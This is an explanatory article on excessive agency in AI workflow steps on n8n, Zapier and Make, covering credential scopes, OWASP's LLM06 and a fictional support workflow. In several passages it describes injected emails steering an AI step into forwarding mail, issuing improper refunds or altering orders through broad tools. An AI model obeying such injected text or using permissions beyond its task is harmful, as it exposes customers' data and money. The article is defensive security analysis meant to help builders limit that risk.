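# Excessive agency in workflow automation: how one AI step comes to hold the credentials of many services

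## What an AI step in a workflow is, and when it has too much power

Workflow automation means connecting online services so that an event in one sets off work in the others. A new order in a web shop can add a row to a spreadsheet, email the customer a receipt and post a note in the warehouse's chat channel. People build such sequences on platforms like n8n, Make and Zapier, mostly by placing blocks on a screen and connecting them. Programmers also build them from scratch. Either way, the builder can now include a language model as a step and let it decide what happens next.

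When a model runs as a step in a workflow, its choices can send mail, change records and pay out money, because the platform already holds the credentials for the accounts involved. A model that only drafts text can at worst produce bad text. Security specialists call it excessive agency when a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Judging whether a workflow has this problem requires some knowledge of how workflows log in to other services.

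### Triggers, steps and stored secrets

A workflow is an automated sequence of steps that starts when some event, called the trigger, occurs. The trigger might be an email arriving, a customer submitting a form, or the clock reaching nine. Each step after that does one job, such as "send an email" or "look up a row", and passes its output along. Zapier calls a workflow a Zap, and Make calls it a scenario. Make calls a step a module, while n8n's *Key concept glossary* calls it a node. Workflows in n8n can also branch, merge and loop.

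Many triggers are webhooks. A webhook is a web address where one program receives messages from another and acts when they arrive. Workflows can also call webhooks. A company can set one up for its refund system, so that a workflow requests a refund by sending an order number to the address. Anyone who learned the address could do the same, so the receiving program usually checks for a secret too. JetBrains, for example, tells customers to create a webhook token when they connect its issue tracker, YouTrack, to n8n. The token is then sent in a header, a labelled line at the top of each message.

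A step that works inside someone's account must prove that it is authorized. The simplest proof is an API key, a long secret string that the service issues to the account holder and the program attaches to every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) Anyone who has the key can use its rights, which on many services cover everything the account can do.

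OAuth is a more careful arrangement. The account holder logs in at the service itself, sees what the platform is asking for, and agrees. The service then gives the platform a token, so the platform never receives the password. The token has a scope, which is the set of operations the service allows its holder to perform. Nylas' *OAuth scopes for email explained*, a guide from a company that sells email connections to developers, explains that the mail provider rejects any call outside the scope, so a read-only token cannot send a message even if the program holding it tries. A model may disregard an instruction, but the mail provider enforces the scope on its own servers, whatever the model has produced.

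These secrets become credentials once a platform stores them for later use. n8n's *Node types* gives API keys, email and password pairs, and long private keys as examples.

### What changes when a model chooses the actions

In an ordinary workflow, the builder makes every decision in advance, so only the data change from run to run. For example, if a form is marked "refund", the workflow sends template B to the address in the third field.

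An AI step is a step in which a language model decides which tools to call and with what values. A tool is an action on offer to the model, such as searching a mailbox or calling a web address. n8n's *What agents do* draws the contrast with what n8n calls a chain, a fixed sequence of calls to AI components. An agent, by comparison, uses the model to determine which actions to take. (n8n's "AI Agent node" is an AI step in this sense. n8n also offers free-standing agents outside any workflow.)

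An AI step runs as a loop. The platform sends the model the builder's instructions, the incoming material and a description of each tool. The model returns the name of a tool and the values to use with it. The platform makes the call with the stored credential and sends the result back to the model, which either returns another call or finishes. One execution of the workflow can therefore contain several rounds, and the model's input in one round affects which calls it returns in the next.

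An unneeded permission is riskier when a model chooses which actions to take. For example, a mailbox token might allow deletion in a workflow that has no step for it. If the steps are fixed, only someone who stole the token could use that permission. But a model with a tool that can delete mail could do so on any run, even though nobody planned for it.

An AI step's reach is everything it can do, given its tools, their settings and the scopes of its credentials. A tool that can only reply to the current message keeps the reach small even when the token behind it is broad. But if a tool can send arbitrary requests under a broad token, the step can do almost everything the token allows. n8n's *How tools work* describes three tools as especially powerful: one runs code, one makes web requests, and one loads any other n8n workflow as a tool.

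### OWASP's definition and its three causes

The standard account of the problem comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation best known for its top-ten lists of security risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a language model, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The last clause matters most for a builder. A model may invent an order number because someone wrote its instructions badly, or follow a hostile instruction in an email. OWASP treats both as the same vulnerability because the system let the resulting action through.

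Prompt injection is hostile text that a model reads and treats as an instruction. The text can come from the person using the model or, indirectly, from an email, document or web page that the model processes on someone's behalf.

OWASP traces excessive agency to three root causes, which often occur together.

- Excessive functionality means that the model has tools it doesn't need. A developer wants the model to read documents from a repository, and the ready-made extension chosen for the purpose can also modify and delete them.
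- Excessive permissions means that the identity behind a tool can do more than the tool's job. An extension that exists to read data connects to the database as a user who may also insert, update and delete rows.
- Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact action goes ahead with no independent check. An extension deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

Excessive functionality and excessive permissions are separate problems, though they are easy to confuse because both can leave the model able to delete something. The builder fixes the first by removing the function from the workflow. Permissions are held at the other service, so removing one requires a narrower credential, which a different person may have to provide.

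OWASP's example is a personal assistant that summarises incoming mail. The assistant only needs to read mail, but its extension can also send it. A malicious email induces the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Any one of three changes would have stopped this: an extension that only reads mail, a token with read-only scope, or a rule that the user presses "send" on every message. This case is easy to fix because the assistant doesn't need to send mail, so the builder loses nothing by removing that ability. A support workflow that must answer customers still needs to send mail, so the first two remedies would only partly work there.

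### Where the risk ranks, and what the ranking measures

Excessive agency ranked sixth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, which is why it was labelled LLM06. OWASP (2026) released the next edition in early August 2026, where excessive agency ranks third, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. OWASP's September 2026 announcement gives the new rank in a quoted statement by Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Two trade reports, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, give the same rank.

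The method behind the list changed between the two editions. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor, a vote among practitioners still counts for three-quarters of the ranking. The other quarter comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti mistakenly calls excessive agency the biggest climber on the list. It rose three places, while unbounded consumption, which runs up computing costs, rose four. More usefully, Bargury reads excessive agency as the risk on which the experts and the incident record agree most clearly.

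Prompt injection would have missed the top ten if the ranking had relied on raw incidents alone. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but a rare attack would also leave few records, and nobody can tell from the count which explanation is correct. The data on excessive agency are probably incomplete too, because vulnerability databases mostly collect flaws in products, and a firm whose AI step emailed the wrong customer has little reason to file a report. Excessive agency's third place is best read as informed professional judgement, partly checked against the incident record, and it gives no estimate of how often workflows go wrong.

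The 2026 edition also distinguishes a model used as a component inside an application from a model that is an actor, with tools to invoke and memory between sessions. OWASP has had a separate list for actors since December 2025. An AI step is hard to place because it is one block in a workflow but also chooses the actions while it runs. OWASP handles the overlap by cross-referencing the actor list from its entry on excessive agency.

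### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Both the worry and the main remedy predate language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for systems that many people share. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, which matters even when nobody is attacking. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects that a privilege has been misused. They offered the principles as guidance rather than absolute rules, and saw a violation as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

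Least privilege deals with how much authority a program has, and a second old idea deals with whose authority it is using at a given moment. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates this second idea with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, let each user name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

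The compiler had the right to access the billing file, but the user did not. According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from both the user who had started it and the company that had installed it, and had no way to keep the two separate. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it.

Two details of the story carry over to AI steps. The first is when the fault appeared. As Hardy pointed out, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and it became wrong when someone later added the permission, though nobody had edited the code. In the same way, a builder can make an AI step that has run well for months dangerous by attaching one more credential, without changing its instructions.

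Hardy considered having the compiler check for the billing file's name and refuse to write to it, but objected that the directory held other sensitive files and that each new one might mean changing the compiler again. Tymshare instead gave programs a way to declare which of two authorities they were using, and soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. With these, the user gives the compiler an object that identifies one file and carries permission to write to it, so the compiler has no need to use its own permission on the user's behalf. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the code-security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents, which it expects to increase the number of confusable deputies.

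If anything, the comparison with the compiler understates the risk of the AI step. The compiler received the user's file name in a separate field, so a programmer could at least see where outside input entered. A model receives the builder's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text.

### A support workflow with five credentials

Suppose a small online shop has a workflow that starts whenever a message reaches its support address. An AI step reads the message, looks up the customer and the order, and writes a reply. If the shop's policy allows a refund, the step requests one, and it leaves a note in the staff chat. The step holds five credentials for this work. One is for the production order API, which belongs to the live system that handles real orders rather than a test copy. As is usual, the builder chose each credential because it worked the first time.

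| Credential | What the task needs | What the credential allows |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox (OAuth token, full access) | Read the customer's message and reply in that thread | Read all mail, send to anyone, permanently delete any message |
| Team chat (bot token) | Post a note in the support channel | Read and post in every channel the bot has joined |
| Customer records (API key) | Look up the customer who wrote | Read, change, export and delete every customer's record |
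| Refund webhook (shared secret) | Request one refund, for the order in question, up to the price paid | Request refunds of any amount, on any order, any number of times |
| Production order API (API key) | Read the status of one order | Read every order, change delivery addresses, cancel orders |

The shop is fictional, but the mailbox row follows real scopes. Google's developer reference page *GmailScopes* describes the full-access scope as permission to read, compose, send and permanently delete all of a user's email. Google tells developers to request it only if their application must delete mail immediately and permanently, which a support workflow doesn't need to do. Google also has separate scopes for viewing and sending mail. If the builder used those two instead of full access, the workflow could still do its task but couldn't delete mail.

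The rest of the gap in that row is harder to close. The viewing scope covers every message in the account, and the sending scope allows mail "on your behalf" to any recipient. Scopes like these separate operations such as reading, sending and deleting. The task is limited to one customer and one thread, but a token for the whole account has no way to specify that limit. Similarly, even a read-only version of the customer-records key would open every customer's record, when the task concerns only one.

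The refund webhook may have no scope at all. Its shared secret proves only that the caller knows the secret. The code behind the webhook has to check that the order belongs to the person who wrote in, that the amount is right and that the shop hasn't already refunded the order. In this example, whoever wrote that code assumed that only careful colleagues would call it.

All three of OWASP's causes can be present here. If the mailbox tools include a delete action, the step has a function it doesn't need. The order key can cancel orders, which is an excessive permission even if no tool currently uses it. If refunds go out without a person seeing them, the step has too much autonomy over money. A builder could fix any one of these and leave the other two in place.

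Considering each row of the table separately understates the AI step's reach, because one model holds all five credentials in the same run. The records key cannot send email and the mailbox token cannot open the customer database, but a step with both can look up a stranger's address and email it to whoever asked. The step also has both of Hardy's sources of authority, since the customer is entitled to ask about their own order and the shop has given the step power over everyone's. Within the workflow, only the model's own judgement prevents a request made under the customer's authority from being carried out under the shop's.

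How much of the right-hand column counts as excess depends on how the shop describes the job. "Answer support email" might fairly include forwarding a complaint to a supplier, which would make sending to an outside address part of the task. A loose enough description would make almost any credential look necessary, so the builder has to decide what belongs in the middle column and write it down before comparing it with anything.

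Some risk would remain even if every credential were limited to exactly what its middle column lists. A mistaken or manipulated run could still refund an order that did not qualify, and whoever caused it could write in again about another order. Each such run would lose the price of one order, but it could not reach the mailbox or other customers' records.

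## How an n8n agent step gets the use of many credentials

In n8n's AI Agent node, the credentials belong to the tools, so the builder of the shop's workflow never gives the model a key or a password. When attaching a mailbox tool, the builder picks a stored mailbox credential from a list, then does the same for the staff chat, the customer records and so on. After five such choices, the step can use five credentials, though the builder has never had to approve them as a set.

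The node needs at least one tool attached, according to n8n's *AI Agent*. n8n's *Tools Agent* lists more than a hundred apps and functions that can serve as tools, including Gmail, Slack, Stripe, Salesforce and Google Workspace Admin.

### One run of the support workflow

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The run then goes roughly like this:

1. The trigger picks up the message and passes its text to the AI Agent node, where it becomes the prompt. The builder's standing instructions go in a separate box, called the system message.
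2. n8n sends the model both texts, along with the name, description and schema of each tool. A schema is a list of the values that a tool takes.
3. The model returns a tool call. Here that might be the name of the order-lookup tool and the order number from the customer's email.
4. n8n finds the tool with that name. The tool's settings contain the ID of a stored credential, so n8n fetches the secret that belongs to the ID, adds it to the request and sends the request to the order API.
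5. The API returns the order, and n8n passes it to the model as the result of the call. The model then calls another tool or finishes.

The kettle case might take five calls: look up the customer, look up the order, request the refund, send the reply and post the note. At one call per round, the model needs six rounds, including a final one to finish. By default, n8n stops the model after ten rounds. This limit prevents an endless loop, but the model can use any tool in any round, and the four remaining rounds are enough for several actions the builder didn't intend.

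### A secret the model uses without seeing it

n8n adds the secret to the request only at the fourth stage, after the model has made its choice. For each type of credential, a developer writes a file that specifies where the secret goes. n8n's *Credentials files* explains that it can go in a header, in the body, or in the query string, which is the part of a web address after the question mark. The model doesn't need the secret and never receives it, so it would not reveal the secret even if it repeated its entire input.

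Even an exported workflow file identifies a credential only by its name and ID. In *HTTP Request JSON variable $fromAI*, a thread on n8n's community forum, a builder posted the full settings of a tool meant to register devices on a company network. The settings include the tool's description and the internal address it calls, but only a name and a short ID for the credential. n8n's *Export and import* says that these IDs aren't sensitive, but that is true only if the server checks who is using an ID. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-42226 Detail* records a flaw, since fixed, in which part of n8n skipped this check, so a logged-in user could supply the ID of someone else's credential and have the server decrypt and use it.

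Keeping the key from the model has a limited benefit. Someone who manipulates the model can't simply have it reveal the key for later use elsewhere. During the run, though, they may still be able to do through the model what they could do with the key. The order API receives a well-formed request with a valid key, and it cannot distinguish a request prompted by the shop's refund policy from one prompted by a stranger's email.

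The separation also depends on the builder storing secrets in the right place. The model can read a token as ordinary text if someone has typed it into the instructions, or into an earlier step whose output goes into the prompt. The first of n8n's (2026) rules for AI assistants that build workflows is to keep secrets out of text fields. Even if the model never sees a key, n8n may send it to the wrong server when the model chooses the web address for a request. Many credentials therefore have a setting that limits the domains to which an HTTP Request node can send them, as n8n's *Create and edit credentials* describes.

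### Which values the builder fixes and which the model fills

Each tool has fields, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. The builder can type a fixed value into a field, write an expression that copies a value from earlier in the workflow, or let the model fill the field. A button beside the field lets the model fill it by inserting a function called `$fromAI()`, which builders can also write by hand.

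The `$fromAI` function takes a key, which is just a name for the value, and optionally a description, a data type and a default. n8n's *Use AI for parameters* explains that these arguments are hints and don't refer to any existing value. Given `$fromAI("email")`, the model looks for an email address in its context, in the input and in what other tools supply. In a chat workflow it may ask the user for one. A longer description, such as "the address of the customer who wrote in", makes the right answer more likely but doesn't check it. Declaring a refund amount as a number should keep the model from returning a sentence, but it won't catch a refund of 9,000 that should have been 9.

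In the shop's workflow, the recipient field in the mail tool determines whom the model can email. If the builder fills the field with an expression that copies the sender's address from the trigger, the model can write a foolish reply but can send it only to that sender. If the builder presses the button that lets the model fill in the field, the model can send mail to any address it has come across. Both versions use the same token and would behave identically in a quick test.

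Builders can also fix part of a field and let the model write the rest. n8n's example is a subject line that always begins "Generated by AI:". n8n calls tools sub-nodes, and an expression in a sub-node always resolves to the first input item, as n8n warns in its notes on the tool that runs other workflows. If the trigger delivers five emails together, an expression for "the sender" could give the first customer's address all five times.

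### Narrow tools and broad ones

Tools differ in how much they let the builder fix.

| Tool | What the builder sets | What the model can supply |
|---|---|---|
| App tool, such as "send a Slack message" | One operation, and any fields worth fixing | The fields left open |
| Database tool | The connection, and the query if the builder writes it | A value within the query, or the whole query |
| Code tool | The program | One input to the program |
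| Workflow tool | Another workflow, with its own steps and credentials | The inputs left open |
| HTTP Request tool | As much of the request as the builder cares to fix | The rest of the request |
| MCP tool | Which of a server's tools to include | The choice of tool and all its values |

The HTTP Request tool can call any service that has a suitable API, and it can use credentials that the builder made for something else. n8n's *Custom API actions for existing nodes* gives the example of Asana, a task manager. A builder who has created a credential for the Asana node, and later wants an operation that the node lacks, can use the same credential in an HTTP Request node with no further setup. This saves work, but it also means that the app tool's short list of operations limits only the app tool. Anything else that uses the credential can do whatever the credential's scope allows. n8n displays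 the scopes of some credential types when the builder selects them, and it lists two for Google Calendar.

An HTTP Request tool can be narrow, however. The builder in the forum thread had fixed the URL, the method and the device group, and meant the model to supply only one device's hardware address. The tool can also pass only chosen fields of a response to the model. n8n's *HTTP Request* recommends this to save money and help the model focus, but it also leaves less data for the model to leak.

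Code tools are usually less dangerous than they sound, because the builder writes the program in advance and the model supplies one input. The program receives that input under the name `query`, according to n8n. A program that converts text to lower case is harmless whatever the model sends, but one that runs its input as a command lets the model do about as much as any tool could.

How much an agent can do with a database depends largely on who writes the query. n8n used to have a SQL Agent, in which the model wrote queries in SQL, the standard database language. It now directs people who want such an agent to the Postgres and MySQL tools. If the model writes the whole query, the only firm limit is what the database allows the account it uses to do. In the forum thread *SQL Tool querys with parameters connected to AI Agent*, someone asks how to have the model fill in a query's parameters.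 A reply recommends putting the query in a separate workflow with declared inputs, such as a date and a time, and letting the model call that workflow.

The main attraction of the workflow tool is that the inner workflow runs as its builder made it, with its own credentials, and the model can only fill the inputs that the builder left open. n8n's *Changelog* says that an agent can add a note to a customer database this way "without ever holding write access". The agent still writes to the database through the workflow, but it can only add notes. If the inner workflow accepted any field name and any new value, the model could change most of a customer's record, even though the agent would still hold no write access.

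The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a service publish tools for AI models to call, through a program called an MCP server. n8n's *MCP servers* says that, compared with a built-in tool, such a server "gives the agent more room, at the cost of control". With a built-in tool, the builder picks one operation and can fix its fields, whereas with a server, the builder can only include or exclude whole tools, and the model supplies every value for whichever tool it calls. For example, the model chooses both the channel and the text when it calls a server tool that sends chat messages.

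According to n8n's *MCP Client Tool*, the node for connecting to a server by hand lets the builder include all the server's tools, a selected list, or all except a selected list. Under the first and last options, if the service later adds a "delete customer" tool, it would presumably become available to the model without anyone changing the workflow. Something similar happened at Tymshare, where a new permission made the compiler's existing code for writing debugging output dangerous.

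### Agents outside a workflow

Version 2.40 of n8n, released on September 21, 2026, added free-standing agents, which people build in a separate Agents tab. Each agent has a model, instructions and tools, and runs the same sort of loop as the AI Agent node. It uses the credentials its builder attached to each tool. People can message it in Slack or Telegram, it can run on a schedule, and a workflow can send it a message and use the answer.

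A free-standing agent can hand work to other published agents, so it can indirectly use their tools as well as its own. It can also have what n8n calls episodic memory, which recalls material from earlier sessions, so it could read something on Monday and send it to someone on Thursday. n8n says the AI Agent node's memory doesn't persist between sessions, so an AI step of that kind has to read and write within one session.

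The feature is still in preview. n8n advises against relying on it in production and recommends requiring approval for tools that write to other systems. It is nonetheless on by default for every plan, including Enterprise, according to n8n's *Build and manage agents*. An administrator can turn it off for a whole installation, but this does not affect AI Agent nodes, which continue to run.

### Working out what a step can reach

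For a given set of tools, an AI step's reach has an exact definition. Take one tool. Its settings permit certain operations, and the scope of its credential permits certain operations at the service. The tool can do only what both permit. The step can do whatever at least one of its tools can do. In symbols, for a step with *n* tools,

R = (T₁ ∩ S₁) ∪ (T₂ ∩ S₂) ∪ … ∪ (Tₙ ∩ Sₙ)

where T is the set of operations that a tool's settings permit, S is the set that its credential's scope permits, ∩ means "in both sets" and ∪ means "in either set". An operation here includes its values, so "send mail to the person who wrote in" and "send mail to anyone" count as different operations. For the refund webhook, which has no scope, S is whatever the code behind it accepts. For a workflow tool, the operations are those that the inner workflow can carry out, given the inputs open to the model.

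Suppose the shop's only mail tool replies to the message that started the run. T then contains one operation, and so does the intersection, even if the mailbox token permits much more. Now suppose the builder adds an HTTP Request tool that uses the same token and lets the model write the request. The reply tool no longer limits what the agent can do with the mailbox, because the union includes everything the new tool can do, however narrow the other tools on that credential are.

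Reach in this sense means only what the model can do through its tools. It doesn't include what someone could do with a stolen token, because the tool settings wouldn't apply and only the token's scope would limit them.

### Sixteen pairs

A list of operations doesn't show how the model can combine them. In a read-to-write pair, the model can read from one service and write what it read into another. For the support workflow, assume that the tools let the model do everything in the right-hand column of the earlier table. It can then read from four services: the mailbox, the team chat, the customer records and the order API. It can write to those four and to the refund webhook. The model can therefore copy data from each of the four readable services into any of four others, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs.

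A fixed workflow for the same job, with no model choosing the actions, would need about four mappings between services, and the builder would draw each one by hand:

- the order's status, from the order API into the reply
- the customer's name, from the customer records into the reply
- the order number and the price paid, from the order API into the refund request
- the complaint, from the mailbox into the staff chat

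No other data would move between services, because the workflow would contain no path for it. In the version with an AI step, the builder draws no mappings, and data can flow through the other twelve pairs as well as these four. Some of these flows are mostly harmless, such as copying a customer's name into the staff chat. But a flow from the staff chat into the mailbox could send colleagues' remarks about a customer to that customer. A flow from the mailbox into the order API could turn an address in a stranger's email into the delivery address on someone else's order.

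The figure of 16 counts possible flows but doesn't measure how likely each one is. It also leaves out flows within one service, which would bring the total to 20. Those can be just as bad. In OWASP's example of the mail assistant, the whole leak happens inside one mailbox.

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of tools. If a step can read from *r* services and write to *w*, and *b* of them allow both, there are *r* × *w* − *b* pairs. Suppose the shop connects a shared calendar that the model can both read and change. The model can now write what it reads in the calendar to any of the five writable services, and what it reads in any of the four readable ones to the calendar. That adds 5 + 4 = 9 pairs, bringing the total to 25. In the fixed workflow, connecting the calendar would add one mapping, or however many the builder chose to draw. A builder who asks only whether the calendar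 tool is safe will miss most of the change, which concerns the other five services.

### Why builders add broad tools anyway

An n8n agent step gets the use of many credentials largely because adding them takes little effort. Before n8n introduced its HTTP tool in version 1.47.0, a builder who wanted a model to fetch a web page had to make a separate workflow and attach it as a tool. n8n's template for the new tool, which survives in a copy, ScraperNode's *Introduction to the HTTP tool*, presents removing this inner workflow as a simplification. It does simplify the work, but the inner workflow was also where a builder had to decide which requests the model could make. MCP servers take even less work. For servers in its registry, n8n describes a one-click connection in which the builder picks a server and signs in, and n8n creates the credential. According to n8n's *MCP credentials*, n8n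 even registers itself with the server automatically by default, so the builder doesn't have to set up an app there first.

The editor's defaults and prompts also influence how builders set up tools. In March 2025 n8n adopted *feat: Hints for tools and agent* (michael-radency, 2025), a contributor's change that shows a hint when a tool leaves nothing for the model to fill in. The hint begins "No parameters are set up to be filled by AI" and points to the button that opens a field to the model. This is often good advice, since a search tool is useless if the model can't supply the search term. But a tool with every field fixed is also the safest kind, and a builder who fixed them all on purpose gets the same hint as one who forgot a setting.

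Builders get little warning of what a credential allows. n8n names a new credential after its node by default, so the list shows something like "Gmail account" whether the token can only read mail or can delete all of it. When an AI assistant builds the workflow and doesn't specify a credential ID, n8n assigns the most recently edited credential of the right type. n8n tells assistants to avoid relying on this, because it can silently pick the wrong credential when there are several.

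People also import and adapt ready-made workflows called templates. n8n links to three that use `$fromAI()`, including a personal assistant on Telegram and a customer-support workflow. An exported workflow doesn't include the secrets, so whoever imports it has to connect their own accounts. The template's author chooses the tools without knowing what those accounts contain, and the person importing it grants the scopes, perhaps without considering why each tool is there.

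These facts describe what n8n makes easy, but they don't show how many builders end up with broader tools than they need. n8n's own guidance instead recommends a built-in tool whenever the builder knows which action the agent needs. Builders often don't know this for a support mailbox, because customers ask for things that nobody listed, such as splitting an order or sending the invoice to an accountant. An agent with only narrow tools can't handle these requests. The builder can either add a narrow tool for each new request or attach one broad tool that handles them all.

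## How Zapier, Make and hand-built agents hold credentials

Much like n8n, Zapier and Make keep secrets away from the model by storing the credential and making the call themselves once the model has chosen a tool. The platforms differ more in how an action becomes a tool. On a new Zapier server for outside AI applications, the model can add tools while it works. On Make, an AI application with enough rights can edit the workflows it is about to run. A programmer who builds an agent by hand has to write the code that separates the model from the credentials, or do without that separation.

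### What a Zapier connection allows

Zapier calls a stored credential an app connection. According to Zapier, each connection links to a single account at another service and lets Zapier read and write data there. People can reuse a connection in many workflows, and one user can have up to 5,000 connections. If the shop's owner connected the support mailbox two years ago to save attachments to a folder, that connection will still be on the list when someone adds an AI step today.

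Zapier connects to each app through an integration, which is a package of triggers and actions for that app. The integration's developer chooses the connection's OAuth scopes, not the builder. According to Zapier's *Change OAuth scope*, the developer can remove a scope only when no action needs it. The scopes must therefore cover the most powerful action in the package, and someone who connects an account just to look things up will probably grant enough access for everything else the integration does. In the formula for reach, S is then the same for every tool on the connection, so only T, the tool's settings, can narrow the reach.

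Existing connections also keep a scope after the developer removes it from the integration, until their owners reconnect the account. Two connections to the same app can therefore have different permissions, depending on when their owners last connected them.

Zapier says it performs only the actions necessary to run a user's workflows, which is a weaker assurance when a model chooses the actions.

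### The AI step inside a Zap

Zapier launched Zapier Central in March 2024, renamed it Zapier Agents in January 2025 and made it generally available in December 2025, according to the AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents*, an entry in a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT. A year later, Zapier is moving those agents into AI by Zapier, a step in an ordinary Zap. It has not set a date for turning Zapier Agents off.

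An AI by Zapier step can use tools if the builder selects a suitable model. To add one, the builder picks an app, one action in that app, and the connected account to use. The builder then decides how the step gets a value for each of the action's fields. Zapier offers four choices:

- The builder sets the value, either by typing it or by mapping it from an earlier step.
- The model picks from a list of options.
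- The model writes the value itself at run time.
- The builder hides the field from the model, which works only for optional fields.

For the shop's mail tool, the builder can map the recipient from the trigger, as in n8n. The refund tool's amount should be the price paid, but if the model looks up the order inside the AI step, no earlier step has that price for the builder to map. A lookup step before the AI step would fix this if the workflow can find the right order without the model's help, but customers don't always include an order number.

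Each tool also has a setting, off by default, that makes the run wait for a person's approval. A run also pauses after using 75 tasks, Zapier's billing unit, though the builder can raise the limit to 500. This limit caps spending and catches a model stuck in a loop, but one badly chosen refund would use far too few tasks to reach it.

The older Zapier Agents gave the model more freedom at the start. According to Zapier, when a builder added an action, the agent tried to set up the connection and all the required fields, which the builder could change afterwards. Approval depended on the prompt's wording, and Zapier's *Add approval steps to your agent's instructions* advised adding a sentence telling the agent to ask for confirmation before going on. The new setting is an improvement because it pauses the run however the prompt is worded.

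Migrating an old agent doesn't bring this improvement automatically, however. Zapier converts the agent into a Zap with a trigger and a single AI step, which contains the original prompt and all the tools. Each tool runs without pausing unless the builder turns on approval for it. A migrated agent's prompt may therefore still contain the instruction to ask first, with no setting to enforce it. The old agent also keeps running until someone turns it off, and Zapier warns that the two may duplicate each other's actions, which in the shop's case could mean refunding the same kettle twice.

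### A Zapier server that adds its own tools

Zapier also runs an MCP server, which lets outside AI applications such as Claude or ChatGPT, called MCP clients, use Zapier's actions. Each tool on the server is a single action in a connected app, and Zapier runs it through the same connections as the user's Zaps. Zapier says the service is on by default for all accounts, including Enterprise ones.

In managed mode, one of a server's two modes, the owner picks the tools on a web page, and the client can't enable more. According to Zapier, the owner can set a specific value for each field, accept a default, give the model a list of options or let the model generate the value. The AI step offers similar controls.

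New servers, however, start in agentic mode. Zapier enables the actions of apps the user has already connected, with a default connection for each app. The model also gets 16 permanent "meta-tools" for managing tools, which let it search Zapier's catalogue of more than 10,000 apps, enable an action and run it. If a request needs an action that isn't enabled, the agent finds and enables it as part of the same request. The user still has to sign in to any app they have never connected.

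The formula for reach assumes a fixed set of tools, but in agentic mode the model can add tools during the conversation. For each connected app, it can then use any action that the catalogue offers and the scope permits. Some servers also have a tool that lets the model write a custom action when no ready-made one fits. Zapier runs the generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but the code has authenticated access to the app's API. On those servers the model can go beyond the catalogue, and its reach comes close to everything the scopes allow. Enterprise administrators can block these API requests for the whole account or for a single app.

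Suppose the shop's owner has connected 12 apps over the years, and each allows both reading and writing. The earlier formula gives 12 × 12 − 12 = 132 read-to-write pairs, compared with 16 in the support workflow. The owner may have made each connection sensibly, for a Zap that did one fixed thing.

Agentic mode makes more sense for the use Zapier seems to have in mind, such as a person chatting with an assistant about their own calendar. That person knows what they asked for, sees the answer, and would find it tedious to enable each action in advance. A support workflow starts with a message from a stranger and runs with nobody watching. Zapier partly accounts for this difference by starting a few clients that run without a conversation, such as the voice-agent platform Vapi, on a server in managed mode. But every client on a server uses that server's mode, so if the owner adds Vapi to an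 existing server in agentic mode, Vapi gets agentic mode too.

Some limits apply in either mode. Automatic set-up covers only the user's own connections. Each app's own permissions still apply, so an employee who can't change someone's employment status in Rippling, a personnel system, can't do it through Zapier either. Companies can also restrict actions. Zapier (2026) gives the example of a sales rep who may read and update contacts in HubSpot, a sales system, but never delete them. As of July 2026, though, a company couldn't restrict actions for the MCP server alone, so forbidding a model to delete contacts also meant forbidding every Zap in the account to delete them.

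### What someone with a Zapier token can do

Every MCP client connects to Zapier at the same web address, so the address alone gives no access. Most clients have the user sign in through OAuth, then store the resulting token themselves. Others need a connection token, which the server's owner generates and pastes into the client's settings.

A connection token is long-lived and belongs to one server. According to Zapier, anyone who holds it can run that server's tools and read the data they return. In agentic mode, those tools include ones that enable further actions, so a token copied from one client's settings could give access to much more than that client ever used. The app credentials stay with Zapier, so the holder doesn't get them. This makes recovery easier than with a batch of stolen API keys, because the owner only has to replace one token. Every copy of the old token then stops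 working at once, and so does every client that used it.

The client can send the token in a header or in the web address. Zapier recommends the header, because an address is more likely to end up in a log, a command history or a configuration file that someone publishes with their code. Zapier tells users to treat the token like a password, and warns that anyone who has an address containing it can run tools and reach the owner's data.

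Such a token can also make a builder's list of credentials misleading. The shop's n8n agent could connect to a Zapier server as an MCP client. The builder would see a single stored credential in n8n, but the AI step could use it to access every app behind the server.

### Agents on Make

Make calls a stored credential a connection. Its current product for building agents is the Make AI Agent (New) app, which was in open beta in July 2026. Make says each tool an agent uses is either one module, such as Gmail's "send an email", or a whole scenario. Builders can also attach outside MCP servers, including those their team uses in assistants like Claude.

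In Make's older agents, the builder picks a module and a connection, then ticks a box labelled "let AI agent decide" beside any field that the model should fill (Make, *Module tools for AI agents*). Make then automatically wraps the module in a small scenario with declared inputs and outputs (Make, *Tools for AI agents*), whereas an n8n builder who wants a narrow tool may have to construct an inner workflow by hand. The builder must open fields to the model one at a time but could still tick every box, so the wrapper doesn't make a tool safe.

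Like Zapier, Make runs an MCP server for outside clients. Here, "scope" has a second meaning, which is what the client may do inside Make. This is separate from what Make may do in Gmail. According to Make, whoever connects the client selects from two groups of scopes.

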